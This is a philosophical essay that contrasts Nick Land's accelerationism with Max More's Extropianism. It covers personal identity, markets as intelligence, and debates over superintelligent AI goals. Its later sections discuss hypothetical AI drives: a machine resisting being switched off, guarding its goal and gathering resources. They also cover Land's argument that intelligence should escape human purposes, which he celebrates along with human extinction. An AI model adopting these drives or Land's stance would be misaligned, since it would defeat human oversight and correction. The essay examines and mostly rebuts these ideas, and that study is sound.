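In his 2018 article, Lê contrasts Land with Good and Vinge. They described the dangers of superhuman machines as a warning, but Lê says Land "actually encourages that we acquiesce" in extinction. In 2026 Lê called Land's thought an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". Hurst also sees exhilaration in Land's thought, along with the view that nobody's feelings will make any difference.

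The passage from "Circuitries" that Lê quotes in support is mostly a forecast. Land expresses approval only when he says that the "high road to thinking" now leads through "a becoming inhuman of cognition". Lê also says that Land was following Vinge, but "Circuitries" appeared a year before Vinge's singularity paper, and the other statement on the singularity that Lê quotes, apart from the famous line in "Meltdown", comes from the 2011 blog post.

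Land's tone elsewhere is better evidence that he enjoyed the prospect. An essay in *e-flux* quotes him on dance music, in which he heard "impending human extinction becoming accessible as a dance-floor".

It is less clear whether Land was recommending anything. In a much later essay, *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he argues that society has run out of time to make decisions, so that "events increasingly just happen". If so, there is little point in telling people to accept extinction, because it would happen either way. Yet in 2012 he had backed a form of government partly because it would protect innovation from short-sighted voters, which makes sense only if politics can affect the speed of change. Land consistently predicted the end of human dominance, usually sounded pleased about it, and was indifferent to what would happen to people.

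### The two worlds again

Suppose the worlds of conversion and replacement end up with the same number of machines, which are equally intelligent and do the same things. In the conversion world, surgeons spent decades replacing each brain a sliver at a time, waiting for the patient to get used to each new part. Everyone kept their values and most of their habits, and nobody can name a day when anyone died. By More's standard, all these people survived becoming machines.

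In the world of replacement, the last people died of old age while the machines kept working. The machines may by coincidence finish the books that people had meant to write, but, as in Brian's case, no human intention caused them to do it, so nobody survives in them. Whether people expected conversion or replacement would also affect how they lived beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* sets out the common view that I have reason for a special concern about some future person only if that person will be me. On that view, people could sensibly save for the machine age for their own sake if they expected conversion, but not if they expected replacement.

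Land would find the same intelligence in both worlds and see no reason to care how it got there. He would also doubt that the converted people were still themselves. In his 1995 essay "Meat", he discusses the cyberpunk dream of escaping from the body into a computer, and expects "a dismantling of the self within a machinic matrix" rather than its survival. If the converted people did keep their old selves, he would presumably regard them as the Human Security System running on better hardware, and prefer replacement.

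The Extropian answer also depends on how fast the conversion happens. If the surgeons convert everybody overnight, the result may be the same machines that a slower conversion would produce, but by More's rule the people could well be gone. More therefore has a reason to slow down that Land lacks. E/acc's writers also expect intelligence to spread beyond biology, but they could be describing either a world where people survive or one where only intelligence does.

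### Robot heirs

Moravec complicates this contrast because he was content for robots to inherit the world, yet the Extropians admired him. The 1996 Principles end with a reading list, and More put Moravec's *Mind Children* among the ten books to read first, though he warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it.

A sentence in the 1998 version is more troubling. In it, More wrote that Extropians see humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", and Land could have agreed with that. A critical chapter in *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008), edited by Bert Gordijn and Ruth Chadwick, argues that the transhumanists' belief in diversity is "perfectly consistent with human extinction" and that there is something nihilistic in preferring many ways of not being human to being human. That is a fair criticism of More's sentence taken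 alone, but his next sentence refers to "our move" to a posthuman condition, so he still expected people to become posthuman.

More's dissertation leaves more room for robot heirs than his Principles do. In chapter 4 he discusses the philosopher Raymond Martin's thought experiment about a painless, one-time operation that can turn you into the person you most want to be. The more it improves you, the more of your memory you lose. Martin expected most people to accept even if the operation ended their identity, and concluded that they care more about becoming their ideal selves than about continuing to exist. More replied that most patients would survive, because memory counts for little and a person's ideal self would keep the values that made it ideal. He conceded, though, that some people would knowingly let a better person replace them, and that people care most about their values continuing,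 more than about their identity as a whole.

More did not apply this to robots, but it extends easily to them. If values matter most, then machines that had learned their values from people would preserve something important even if every person died. Moravec's robots, which he thought of as humanity's children, might do this, but the unrelated machines in the world of replacement would not.

Land did not want heirs of that kind. In "Meltdown" he quotes the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, who feared that parents in a culture obsessed with the future would stop passing wisdom and trust on to their children. Csicsery-Ronay compared this to an attack by psychopathic children on narcissistic parents. Land replies "It's war" and calls Csicsery-Ronay's outlook profoundly conservative.

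### A survivor with nothing in common

Gradual conversion has its own problem. If the converted world runs for ten thousand years, its inhabitants keep changing at a comfortable pace until none of their original memories, desires or values remain. On More's view, they have still survived. In chapter 3 he writes that he will survive even if his connectedness to his present self eventually falls to zero, as long as the chain of continuity never breaks. Parfit, as More reads him, would care no more about such a remote successor than about a stranger. Vinge had raised a similar doubt about minds that live for thousands of years.

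More distinguished surviving from having a reason to care about surviving. He used Parfit's example of a young revolutionary who fears becoming a contented defender of the status quo. More agreed that the older man would be the same person, but he would lack what the younger man wanted to preserve. Still, More thought that people can reasonably care about a distant future self more than the surviving links between them would justify. They may value their life as a whole, the later self may be closer to their ideal, or changing themselves may be one of their main aims.

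He hoped to keep almost everything he liked about himself as a small part of something far grander. On his account, such growth does not reduce connectedness, because he measured it by how much of the old self remains, however small a share of the new self that is.

This works for a mind that grows around its old values, but much less well for one whose values drift, because More had made values the core of a person. Each change may please the person who makes it, even though the person at the start would have hated the result. At that point the converted machines have no more in common with their human predecessors than the replacements do, and only their history is different. More thought that history mattered, and he distinguished changes that people choose, or at least absorb, from changes that others force on them. Land would ask why anyone should care about the history once the machines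 have nothing left in common with the people they came from.

In *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, published in an anthology that More co-edited, Hughes (2013) complained that transhumanists had yet to face the case against a lasting self. The complaint is unfair to More's dissertation but fair to his Extropian Principles, which offered readers an unlimited lifespan without mentioning that they might eventually share nothing with the people they had once been.

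## Is the market a tool of free people or an intelligence of its own?

Max More wanted people to direct their own transformation, and he expected free markets to supply the means. Land expected those markets to take control of events away from people altogether. Their disagreement is relevant to e/acc's origins because one of the movement's founding texts calls capitalism a form of intelligence, and Andreessen's manifesto praises a "techno-capital machine".

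### Knowledge that nobody has in full

The Extropians took much of their economics from Hayek. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek asked how an economy can use facts scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on another continent use less of it without hearing about the mine. According to Econlib's *Spontaneous Order*, Hayek argued that markets handle more information in this way than any planner could master, even with a computer. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (Barry, 1982), an essay that More cited, adds that prices coordinate people who know the purposes of only a handful of their fellow citizens.

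In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) gave the Extropian version of the argument. He distinguished designed orders, such as a car or a computer program, from spontaneous orders, which nobody designs, such as a language or a species. He accepted that some things, such as a paper, need a designer, but he thought societies do best as spontaneous orders with many designed ones inside them. A central planner would fail, he argued, partly because official statistics are inaccurate and already out of date when they appear. Much of what a good producer knows is also skill that she cannot put into words, so she could not report it to a planner, but in a market her prices reflect it.

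More denied that the market has a goal. A dictator may run an economy to win a war, but a market exists for no particular purpose, so people with very different purposes can all use it. They only have to respect one another's ownership of themselves and their property. He compared socialists to religious believers, because both see a complicated order and assume somebody must have planned it.

He also saw uses for markets inside machines. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler had proposed "agoric" computing, from the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs bid against each other for memory and pay more when demand is high. More thought such bidding could help coordinate the parts of an artificial intelligence.

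### Law, money and bets

The same issue of *Extropy* included *Privately Produced Law*, which More's friend Tom Morrow wrote under his real name. Bell (1991) argued that law, which even most libertarians left to the state, is older than states and could do without them. In Anglo-Saxon England, groups of ten or twelve neighbours vouched for each other's good behaviour and paid the fine if a member broke the law. This gave them a reason to watch one another and expel persistent offenders, whom hardly anyone else would then deal with. Murderers paid compensation to the victim's family. According to Bell, kings gradually redefined such wrongs as crimes against the state and kept the fines.

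Bell wanted courts to compete for customers again. He pointed out that anyone can declare a winner in a dispute, so a private court would have to earn a reputation for judgments that people respect. He compared it to a private bank, whose notes circulate only as long as people trust it to redeem them. As evidence of demand, he cited the American Arbitration Association, which took on 52,520 cases in 1989, over 36 per cent more than in 1980. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner had objected that private judges depend on state courts to back up their decisions. Bell replied by pointing to the law merchant, the rules medieval traders had developed and applied for themselves.

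Competing laws might not be libertarian, however. In a July 1997 mailing-list post, Hal Finney pointed out that if a large majority despises some freedom, living under a law that protects that freedom could become too expensive. The Extropians also tried competing legal codes among themselves. The *Cyphernomicon*, a compendium of notes on cryptography and politics, says the experiment was not very successful.

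Finney was more interested in money, and in "Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash" (*Extropy*, 1993) he explained a digital cash scheme by the cryptographer David Chaum. A bank certifies a digital coin without seeing its serial number, so when a shop later deposits the coin, the bank can tell that it is genuine but not who spent it. Like Bell's courts, the scheme would give individuals a service without requiring them to trust the state.

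Robin Hanson proposed a market in forecasts in *Idea futures* (Hanson 1992), another *Extropy* article. People would bet on disputed questions, and the odds would show what the best-informed people believed. If a ticket pays one dollar if somebody builds a certain machine by a certain date, a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 per cent. An engineer who knows that the machine is nearly ready can profit by buying tickets, and her buying raises the price, so other people learn from it. Hanson complained, and repeated in a later summary of the idea, that the public rewards experts for good stories and not for being right. He argued that if they had to bet, "clueless pundits would learn to stay away".

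### A principle that More gave up

More's 1991 list of Extropian Principles had "Cooperative Diversity" in place of Spontaneous Order, according to a mailing-list exchange five years later. More (1992) included Spontaneous Order in *The Extropian Principles V. 2.01*, and by 1995 he was predicting that democracy would give way to a "polycentric system of distributed power". Some members had doubts about the principle, including Hanson, who told the list in 1996 that he had trouble seeing why it was so central. In the same debate, More wrote that the only way he knew to tell a good economic result was by the free choices of individuals making contracts with each other.

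Two years later he removed it. In October 1998, More told the list that he still considered markets the best arrangement in most cases, but no longer wanted to make them essential to being an Extropian. He would accept even a system without money if somebody could make it work and it left people free to experiment. Later that month he announced the replacement, "Open Society". The new text rejects central control as firmly as the old one, but says that Extropians treat no economic structure as an end in itself.

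More could give up markets as a principle because he had always valued them for what people could do with them. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) also warned readers that extropy, his movement's central term, was only a metaphor and not "a real entity or force", but Land gave no such warning about capital.

### Land's argument, step by step

Land started with an observation by Deleuze and Guattari. Older societies had rules that tied land to families, workers to lords and crafts to guilds. Capitalism loosens these ties by turning land, work and skill into things that anyone with money can buy. Deleuze and Guattari called this "deterritorialization". They also thought that capitalism brings back old forms, including states, nations and families. Land kept the idea that capitalism dissolves old ties but dropped the idea that it restores them. When Lê asked him in *A Conversation with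 Nick Land (Part 2)* whether Deleuze and Guattari had really been in favour of capitalism, Land said that he didn't "really care what they wanted".

Land then needed to explain why the dissolving should speed up. The usual view in cybernetics was that positive feedback soon destroys a system or burns itself out, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the howl rises until the amplifier reaches its limit. In "Circuitries", Land called this short-range runaway and distinguished it from a long-range kind, in which a system redesigns itself as it grows and so overcomes limits that would have stopped it. He thought commerce and industry formed a circuit of this second kind, in which revenue from wider markets pays for better machines, better machines make cheaper goods, and cheaper goods widen the market again.

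"Machinic Desire" takes the largest step, from describing the market as a process that feeds itself to describing it as one that thinks. Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the economy, meaning that the intelligence is in the buying and selling, not in any participant. Hayek had already argued that markets use information no single person has. Land went further, concluding that capitalism was itself an artificial intelligence in the making. It had to "assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources", and the enemy was what he called the Human Security System.

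Buyers and sellers don't need to know that they are building anything. Land considers greed an outdated psychological idea. A man who has ten billion dollars and works to double it doesn't need the second ten billion for himself, so Land treats his striving as part of the machinery. Land expected automated finance to replace even such men, until human ownership of capital was as "vacuously nominal as democratic sovereignty". The essay contains no measurements to support these claims and no account of what evidence would count against them.

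Means-ends reversal is Land's claim that tools built for human purposes come to set the purposes themselves. Marx had noticed something like it in money. In a passage quoted in Neon Vagabond's *Marx and the Austrian School*, he wrote that money at first seems valuable only because it represents goods, but eventually goods seem valuable only because they represent money. In his conversation with Land, Lê explained how this could happen to a whole economy. Producers who spend their profits on themselves fall behind those who buy better equipment, so competition forces everyone to invest. Competition also determines which equipment is better, because producers who own better equipment can undercut the rest. Better production, which began as a way to get what people wanted, becomes what everyone has to aim for.

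Land told Lê that he agreed with a huge amount of this, but not that it must happen everywhere. He thinks capitalism broke out in northern Italy because the city states there could not agree on anything. If one city turned away a military engineer, he could sell his invention to its rival. But China was for centuries "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening". So the reversal depends on rivalry, and a power without rivals might prevent it.

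Land restated the theory twice in the 2010s, each time in more abstract terms. His essay *Teleoplexy*, which Urbanomic published in 2014, defines acceleration as the time structure of capital accumulation. It uses a new adjective, "techonomic", for the joint process of technology and capital. Land's 2017 introduction to accelerationism reduces capital to growth for its own sake and calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master."

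In the 2017 text, Land also says that anything able to keep up acceleration is capital by definition. He uses this to dismiss left-wing accelerationism, since any socialist system that worked would count as capital. But a definition can't settle a question of fact. If a planned economy outgrew every market economy, Land could protect his theory by calling the plan capital, but then we could learn nothing from the theory about whether markets are necessary.

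### A firm without managers

Suppose three siblings own a grain-trading company. Its managers decide what to buy, where to store it and when to sell. The siblings replace the managers with software that does all this faster and reinvests the profits in more silos and computers.

In More's terms, the siblings have exchanged one tool for another. More told the mailing list in 1996 that the market is a spontaneous order but that corporations are typically designed ones, and the siblings have redesigned theirs. The software reads prices and so uses what farmers and bakers know about their own businesses. The company may lose something if its old managers understood their customers in ways they could never have explained to a programmer. In that case a rival that kept its managers will do better, and the siblings can hire theirs back.

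In Land's terms, the siblings have handed a little more of the human world over to the market. Rivals were already using the software, and a firm that refused it would have gone under, so the siblings did not choose it as freely as they think. The managers were human parts in a circuit that turns money into more money, and faster software replaced them. The siblings are still part of that circuit, and their role is now to sign the accounts.

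Now suppose the siblings want to spend half of each year's profit on enjoying themselves, while the software's projections favour reinvesting all of it. On More's account, the siblings get their way. They own the company, so they can change the software's instructions or sell the company, and a market order doesn't require firms to grow. On Land's account, they get their way only for a while, because control of the grain trade will pass to firms whose owners don't interfere.

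Suppose the siblings' company and a rival each start with £100 million of capital and earn 10 per cent a year. The siblings take out half the profit, so their company's capital grows by 5 per cent a year, while the rival reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years the siblings' company has about £1.15 billion and the rival about £11.7 billion. The siblings' share of the two firms' combined capital has fallen from half to about 9 per cent.

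Max More could reply that the siblings are more than eleven times as rich as when they started and have had fifty years of dividends. They wanted an income rather than a large share of the world's grain silos. Land would reply that people like them no longer decide the future of the trade. Both would be right about this case, though it favors Land by assuming that a firm earns the same return however large it gets.

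One test of the two accounts is whether the siblings can afford to take the money. Ownership has become nominal, as Land said it would, if rivals' costs fall so fast that any firm paying dividends soon goes bankrupt, but not if owners across the economy keep spending much of their profit for decades. Land's complaint to Lê is some evidence against the reversal. He said that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs and spend the eggs on other projects instead of reinvesting them in production. The Extropians would have wanted owners rather than governments to do the spending, but either way people are still using the output for their own purposes.

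### Shared ground

Land has always been closer to the Extropians' economists than his vocabulary suggests. He told Lê that in general outlook "Hayek is the guy", and he praised Ludwig von Mises for giving the most systematic account of capitalism. *Teleoplexy* opens by explicitly drawing on the idea of "roundaboutness" from a third Austrian, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk.

Böhm-Bawerk explained roundaboutness with a farmer who needs drinking water. The farmer can walk to the spring and drink from his hands, or first make a bucket, or spend much longer building a wooden channel that brings the water to his house. Each successive method takes more work before the first drink and gives more water afterwards. Capital consists of such detours. In Böhm-Bawerk's example the detour ends with somebody drinking. Land's definition includes only the diversion of resources from consumption into better equipment,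 and without the eventual consumption, roundaboutness looks very much like means-ends reversal.

Not all of the Austrians would have accepted the change. Lê notes that Mises repeatedly rejected the idea of the market as an autonomous machine and traced everything in it back to the decisions of individuals. Hayek leaves more room for Land's view and, surprisingly, so does More. In 1991, More compared the brain to an economy and described the brain as a spontaneous order with nothing in charge. A reader might ask why a mass of traders can't be intelligent if a mass of neurons can be, without a central processor. More did not raise that question, and used the comparison only to suggest how engineers might build better machines.

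Both sides also came to value exit, the freedom to leave a bad arrangement instead of arguing about it. Land defended it in "The Dark Enlightenment" as an alternative to democratic debate. Bell had already quoted a historian's remark that a medieval serf might run to the town court for protection against his master, and More's Open Society allowed strict hierarchies as long as their members could leave. The Extropians were thinking of people escaping a bad ruler, while Land has often been more concerned with capital escaping anyone who might restrain it, which he called "capital escapology" in his conversation with Lê.

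Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, appealed to both Land and the Extropians. Finney, an Extropian, received the first Bitcoin payment. In his long study *Crypto-Current* (2018), Land admired Bitcoin for doing without any trusted authority. Enthusiasm for Bitcoin or for exit therefore can't show whether a later writer learned from Land or from the Extropians. If the writer says who or what is supposed to benefit, that is better evidence.

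### Can a market want anything?

The obvious objection to Land is that a market has no aims. People buy and sell for their own reasons, and "capital wants to grow" is shorthand for the combined effect of millions of people doing so. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on Land's concept of capital, accepts that he describes real and important tendencies in capitalism, but finds contradictions in his philosophy that give good reason to doubt that capital is breaking away from human subjectivity.

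Land can answer that he never meant aims like people's. "Machinic Desire" describes the desire in its title as "efficient and not aspirational", meaning that it lies in what a system does and nobody has to feel it. Natural selection has no wishes, yet it has produced eyes and wings that look as though somebody wanted them. Likewise, if firms that reinvest keep displacing firms that don't, the economy will end up made up of firms that behave as if growth were their purpose, whatever their owners want. Mises could trace every step back to somebody's decision, but the outcome would be just as hard to escape.

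This is a good reply, but it proves less than Land claimed. Trees in a forest grow tall because each would otherwise stand in its neighbours' shade. They would get as much light if they all stayed short, and the forest as a whole has no aim of growing tall. Competition can force everyone to pursue something that no larger mind is pursuing. Land comes close to saying this when he tells Lê that capitalism is basically "the exploitation of the coordination problem", the difficulty that rivals have in agreeing on what would suit them all. People caught in such a problem have lost some control, but not necessarily to an intelligence.

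The word "intelligence" fits the market better if it means only the ability to solve problems. Hayek's market turns up substitutes for tin that no planner had thought of. But the search happens because people want tins, and the grain company would fail if nobody ate bread. As long as the final customers are human, their wishes keep entering the system from outside. Land's stronger claim could hold only in an economy where machines sell mostly to other machines. The programs in More's agoric computer would trade like that, though a programmer would still decide the system's purpose.

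Lê suggested to Land that if capitalism is an artificial intelligence, as Land argues, then communism, fascism and social democracy are all attempts to make it safe for people by abolishing or subordinating it. Land agreed that opposing capitalism and trying to make AI safe are at least strongly analogous. More opposed central control because it stops people from pursuing their own goals. He would treat a tax on the grain company and a limit on what its software may do as separate questions, and would ask in each case whose freedom was at stake.

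## Can people choose what a superintelligence will want?

A limit on what the grain company's software may do is useful only as long as people can enforce it. Once a machine is far more intelligent than people, they will depend on its goals. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both took part in Extropian debates in the 1990s, came to believe that a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal, so people must choose its goal carefully before they build it. Land believes that the only goal that can last is becoming more intelligent, and that people can't choose a different one.

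### Paperclips, drives and friendliness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and on a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, an agent could sit almost anywhere. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It may understand people perfectly, but it still turns them into paperclips because it can use their atoms.

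According to *Anthropol*, a summary of lectures Land gave in 2015, Land traced the thesis to the philosopher David Hume, who thought reason was the slave of the passions. On Hume's view, a belief doesn't move anyone to act unless they also want something. Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip people make. To earn the money, people would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and pick the plan that would yield the most. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could choose plans the same way, so being good at planning doesn't require a sensible goal.

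Yudkowsky also defends the stronger claim that an intelligent machine is no harder to build if its goal is strange, apart from any difficulty in working out how to achieve that goal. Neither claim is a forecast of the goals real machines will have.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that very different final goals call for the same means. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. It would collect resources, use them efficiently and improve its own intelligence. It would also protect its goal, since a later version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. A machine built to cure cancer would have the same reasons. A few goals, such as switching itself off, would not give a machine these reasons. People now call these common aims basic AI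 drives, or Omohundro drives.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's project of building a superintelligence whose goals are good for people and stay that way. A pleasant-sounding goal is not enough. If engineers tell the machine to make people happy and teach it to recognise happiness by smiles, it might cover the planet in tiny smiley faces. But if they get the goal right, the machine's drive to protect it would work in people's favour. Yudkowsky imagines somebody offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that they would if he took it. A friendly superintelligence would refuse to become unfriendly for the same reason. Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer, rather than fixing their present opinions forever.

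### Are the drives the only real goals?

Land attacked this way of thinking in short posts on his blog, Xenosystems, in 2013 and 2014. In "Against Orthogonality", he started from the drives, which his opponents already accepted. The blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes the main passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, in which Land claims that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes." His evidence came from evolution: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy is overgrowth, as when a muscle swells with use. On Land's account, people want food, company and knowledge for their own sake only because these desires once helped their ancestors survive and breed.

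Pollack finds this account plausible, and it probably is, but it doesn't support Land's conclusion. If means can grow into ends, then ends exist, and people can go on pursuing them after they stop serving their original purpose. People who use contraception still want sex. In the same way, if engineers rewarded a machine for making paperclips, it could come to want paperclips for their own sake. Land's evidence explains where final goals come from, but it doesn't show that they all turn back into drives.

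Land also ruled out looking for purposes beyond nature. Pollack, who leaves room for God, replied that Land could believe there are none but could not know it. He added that if Land is right and nature has no purpose, people may choose whatever goals they like, and Pollack chose human ones.

In two later posts, Land turned from where goals come from to how a mind treats them. A machine that improves itself has to examine how it thinks, and Land could not believe that it would examine everything except its goal. In "Stupid Monsters", he claimed that an advanced intelligence "has to be a volitionally self-reflexive entity", meaning that its thinking changes its own will. In "More Thought", he compared this to the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation. He also argued that nobody has ever managed to tie a mind to a fixed purpose. Natural selection did not make people care only about spreading their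 genes, and Moses had little more success in binding people to his commandments. Land even took the late arrival of large brains in evolution as a sign that "mind-slaving is a tough-to-impossible problem". A more ordinary explanation is that brains use a lot of energy and may not be worth it until animals can learn from one another.

Yudkowsky cites the same failure of natural selection as evidence that Friendly AI will be hard to build. It shows that a mind may not keep the goal its maker intended. But people who stopped caring about their genes did not all start caring about intelligence instead. Some devoted themselves to monastic life, chess or animal welfare. A mind can also examine a goal without giving it up. It needs some standard to judge the goal by, and a paperclip maximiser would judge a change of goal by whether it led to more paperclips.

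In the 2015 lectures, Land complained that the paperclip maximiser was an odd example because making paperclips does not make a machine smarter. He thought a machine could set off an intelligence explosion only if it had from the start a drive to increase its intelligence. He named this drive the will-to-think and described it as a "diagonal" across Bostrom's graph, since it is both a motive and an ability. But Omohundro had already explained how a machine could seek intelligence as a means to another goal, as a student can work hard at chemistry for years because she wants a doctor's salary.

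Land's "Pythia Unbound" is more celebration than argument. He retells a cautionary tale about an oracle, a machine built only to answer questions, follows it until the machine is preparing for the sun's eventual expansion, and takes the machine's side. He finds it condescending to suppose that such a mind would keep a goal people had given it. Critics on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, replied that this gives no reason why the mind would drop the goal.

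### Who wins the race?

Land has a better argument from competition. In "Hell-Baked", he wrote that "everything of value has been built in Hell", by which he meant the killing that natural selection requires. He expected machines to face similar pressure. According to *Anthropol*, he told his students that American safety rules would be useless if they slowed development even slightly, because Chinese competitors would ignore them. A mind that devotes all its resources to improving itself should overtake one that has to stop and ask permission.

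This is a serious problem for Friendly AI, because checking a machine's goals takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. It is much less of a problem for the paperclip maximiser, which doesn't have to make any paperclips until it has beaten everyone else. Until then it can behave just like a machine that values intelligence for its own sake, and competition can't favour one over the other if they do the same things.

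In 2026 an accelerationist who writes as lumpenspace tried to close this gap in a post on LessWrong. He conceded that a paperclip maximiser is possible, but argued that keeping its goal would put it at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human word for a bit of bent wire, so each time the machine understood physics more deeply, it would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip. A rival whose only goal was to become more capable would have less to reinterpret, and over a long enough competition it should win. As evidence, lumpenspace pointed out that human desires have broadened as people learned more. An urge to explore the next valley eventually led to maps of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. That is a fair example, but the taste for sugar has not broadened in the same way.

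If keeping its goal slows a machine's growth, whether this matters depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose two machines each start with a kilogram of hardware and keep doubling in size until the faster one reaches about 10^53 kilograms, roughly all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. That takes only about 176 doublings. If keeping its goal slows the other machine's growth by 0.1 per cent, the faster machine ends up only about 13 per cent larger. If the slowdown is 10 per cent, the faster machine ends up about 200,000 times larger. Nobody has measured the real figure, and lumpenspace doesn't estimate it. This calculation also leaves out fighting, in which a small lead might be enough to win.

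Even if lumpenspace is right, people gain no protection, as he says himself. He expects selection to favour intelligence, and thinks intelligence has no particular need of human beings. Shapira reports in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* that lumpenspace gives a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence superseding humanity and doesn't mind the prospect.

### The Gandhi pill

With his last argument, Land aims to persuade people as well as predict what machines will do. In "Will-to-Think", he changed the pill in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. Yudkowsky's Gandhi knew that the pill would make him a killer. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change what he wants, perhaps radically, and he could understand the changes only after taking it.

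Land treated the choice as a yes-or-no question: "Is there anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing? He thought any answer except no was "self-destructively contradictory". His view is appealing because Gandhi thinks he has good reasons to reject violence. If the reasons are good, a more intelligent Gandhi should see them more clearly, and if they are bad, he should want to find out. By refusing the pill, he seems to admit that closer examination might show his beliefs to be wrong.

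But this assumes that the pill can change his mind only by showing him better reasons. Land's description also allows it to make him cleverer and, as a side effect, crueller. Gandhi can refuse because of that risk without distrusting intelligence. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the pill will make him a better peacemaker, who saves an extra million lives, and a 10 per cent chance that it will make him a brilliant warlord, who causes 20 million deaths. On average, taking the pill would lead to a net loss of 1.1 million lives. He can work this out with the intelligence he already has and act on it without contradiction. If the chance of becoming a warlord were low enough, he should take the pill.

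He also has options besides taking or refusing this pill. One critic on LessWrong suggested that he could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to damage his values. Or he could first study what values are and what it would mean to corrupt them, then decide about the pill.

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who had recently reviewed Land's posts, replied that this would not solve Gandhi's problem, because years of studying ethics would probably change his values too. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, has reasoned himself into rejecting much of ordinary morality. On Taylor's reading, the pill is just a stand-in for thinking, and nobody can guarantee the result of thinking in advance.

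The critic answered that some people think hard about ethics, decide there are no moral facts to discover, and keep the values they had. So thinking doesn't have to change values. Even if it always does, it matters how the change happens. A Gandhi who studies for years can test each new idea against his other beliefs and go back if he has made a mistake. Max More would favour the slow course for the same reason, since his rule is that people survive changes they have time to absorb. He would object much less to the pill if Gandhi could take it in small doses.

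Land ended by asserting that "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia", his name for a pure, unconfined intelligence, and concluded that Pythia is what we really want. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a means to what we want isn't necessarily what we really want. Pollack's own example of a means is the car he has to get if he wants to drive to Akron.

People can also value intelligence alongside other things. Two friends who hope to stay friends for centuries would probably want each other to keep learning, because otherwise they would run out of things to talk about. They would have a reason to think more for the sake of the friendship, and no obvious reason to end it as a result.

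The argument also carries a threat, since Land pointed out that some people will take the pill whatever Gandhi does and asked who was going to win. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), objects to treating whatever wins as true or right. A warlord who conquers a pacifist country has not refuted pacifism, but Gandhi still has to take him into account. If refusing the pill only means that violent men take it and rule him, refusing may not protect what he cares about. He would do better with an agreement that nobody takes it, if anyone could enforce one.

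### Could one power stop the competition?

Bostrom calls a single power with no serious rivals a singleton. It could be a world government or a machine that got far enough ahead to disarm everyone else. Once it existed, competition would no longer force it to improve, and it might keep whatever goal it had when it won. This could be the best outcome for people or the worst. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, hoped in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) that a superintelligence on humanity's side would win so quickly that it could end destructive competition for good. But a paperclip maximiser that won the same way could fill the universe with paperclips.

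Lumpenspace calls this possibility his opponents' strongest argument. He replies that a ruler without rivals would still have to repair itself, watch for surprises, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't yet imagine. That's true, but it only shows that the ruler has to stay intelligent, which it could do without valuing intelligence for its own sake. It could also keep copies of its original goal, compare itself with them regularly and undo any drift. Rivalry might break out among its own parts, and no one knows whether its checks would hold for billions of years, but they wouldn't need to hold that long for the original goal to determine what happens to people.

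Land has made a concession that is hard to reconcile with his argument. Talking to Lê, he imagined the West collapsing and China becoming the dominant world power. He thought China's rulers would then be free from the pressure of competition and could bring capitalism back under control. He disliked the idea but did not call it impossible. If a human government could control capitalism, which Land regards as an intelligence, then a machine far more capable than any government could surely control its rivals.

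Taylor found a similar difficulty in Land's political theory. Land admired governments that run like companies and learn from experiments, because they discover what works before a rival destroys them. Taylor asked what would happen if a government became very good at this. It could work out in advance what competition would select and adopt it, so nobody would gain by leaving. It would also be much faster than evolution, which works only as the losers die off. The better Land's theory of government is, the more reason there is to think that one regime might end the competition between governments.

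Competition makes Land's forecast more likely as long as there are several strong competitors and none can stop the others. People would then struggle to keep a machine tied to human goals, because someone else would build one without the restriction. But his claim that intelligence must prevail depends on those conditions lasting forever.

### A position between Land and Yudkowsky

Taylor used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded to speed up AI before safety became its main concern. In *Book review*, written as jessicata (2024), she judged that Land had defeated a crude version of orthogonality, in which people already have a complete set of values and think only to satisfy them. She did not think he had refuted Yudkowsky. She set out her own view, which she calls the obliqueness thesis, separately in 2024. She argues that greater intelligence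 tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

One of her arguments concerns consistency. Imagine a woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Starting with tea, she will pay a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to get back to tea, which leaves her with the same drink and three pence poorer. A more intelligent agent would notice the problem and fix its preferences, so its values would change as it grew smarter. This doesn't prove Land right, though, because an agent can be consistent about wanting tea, paperclips or world peace.

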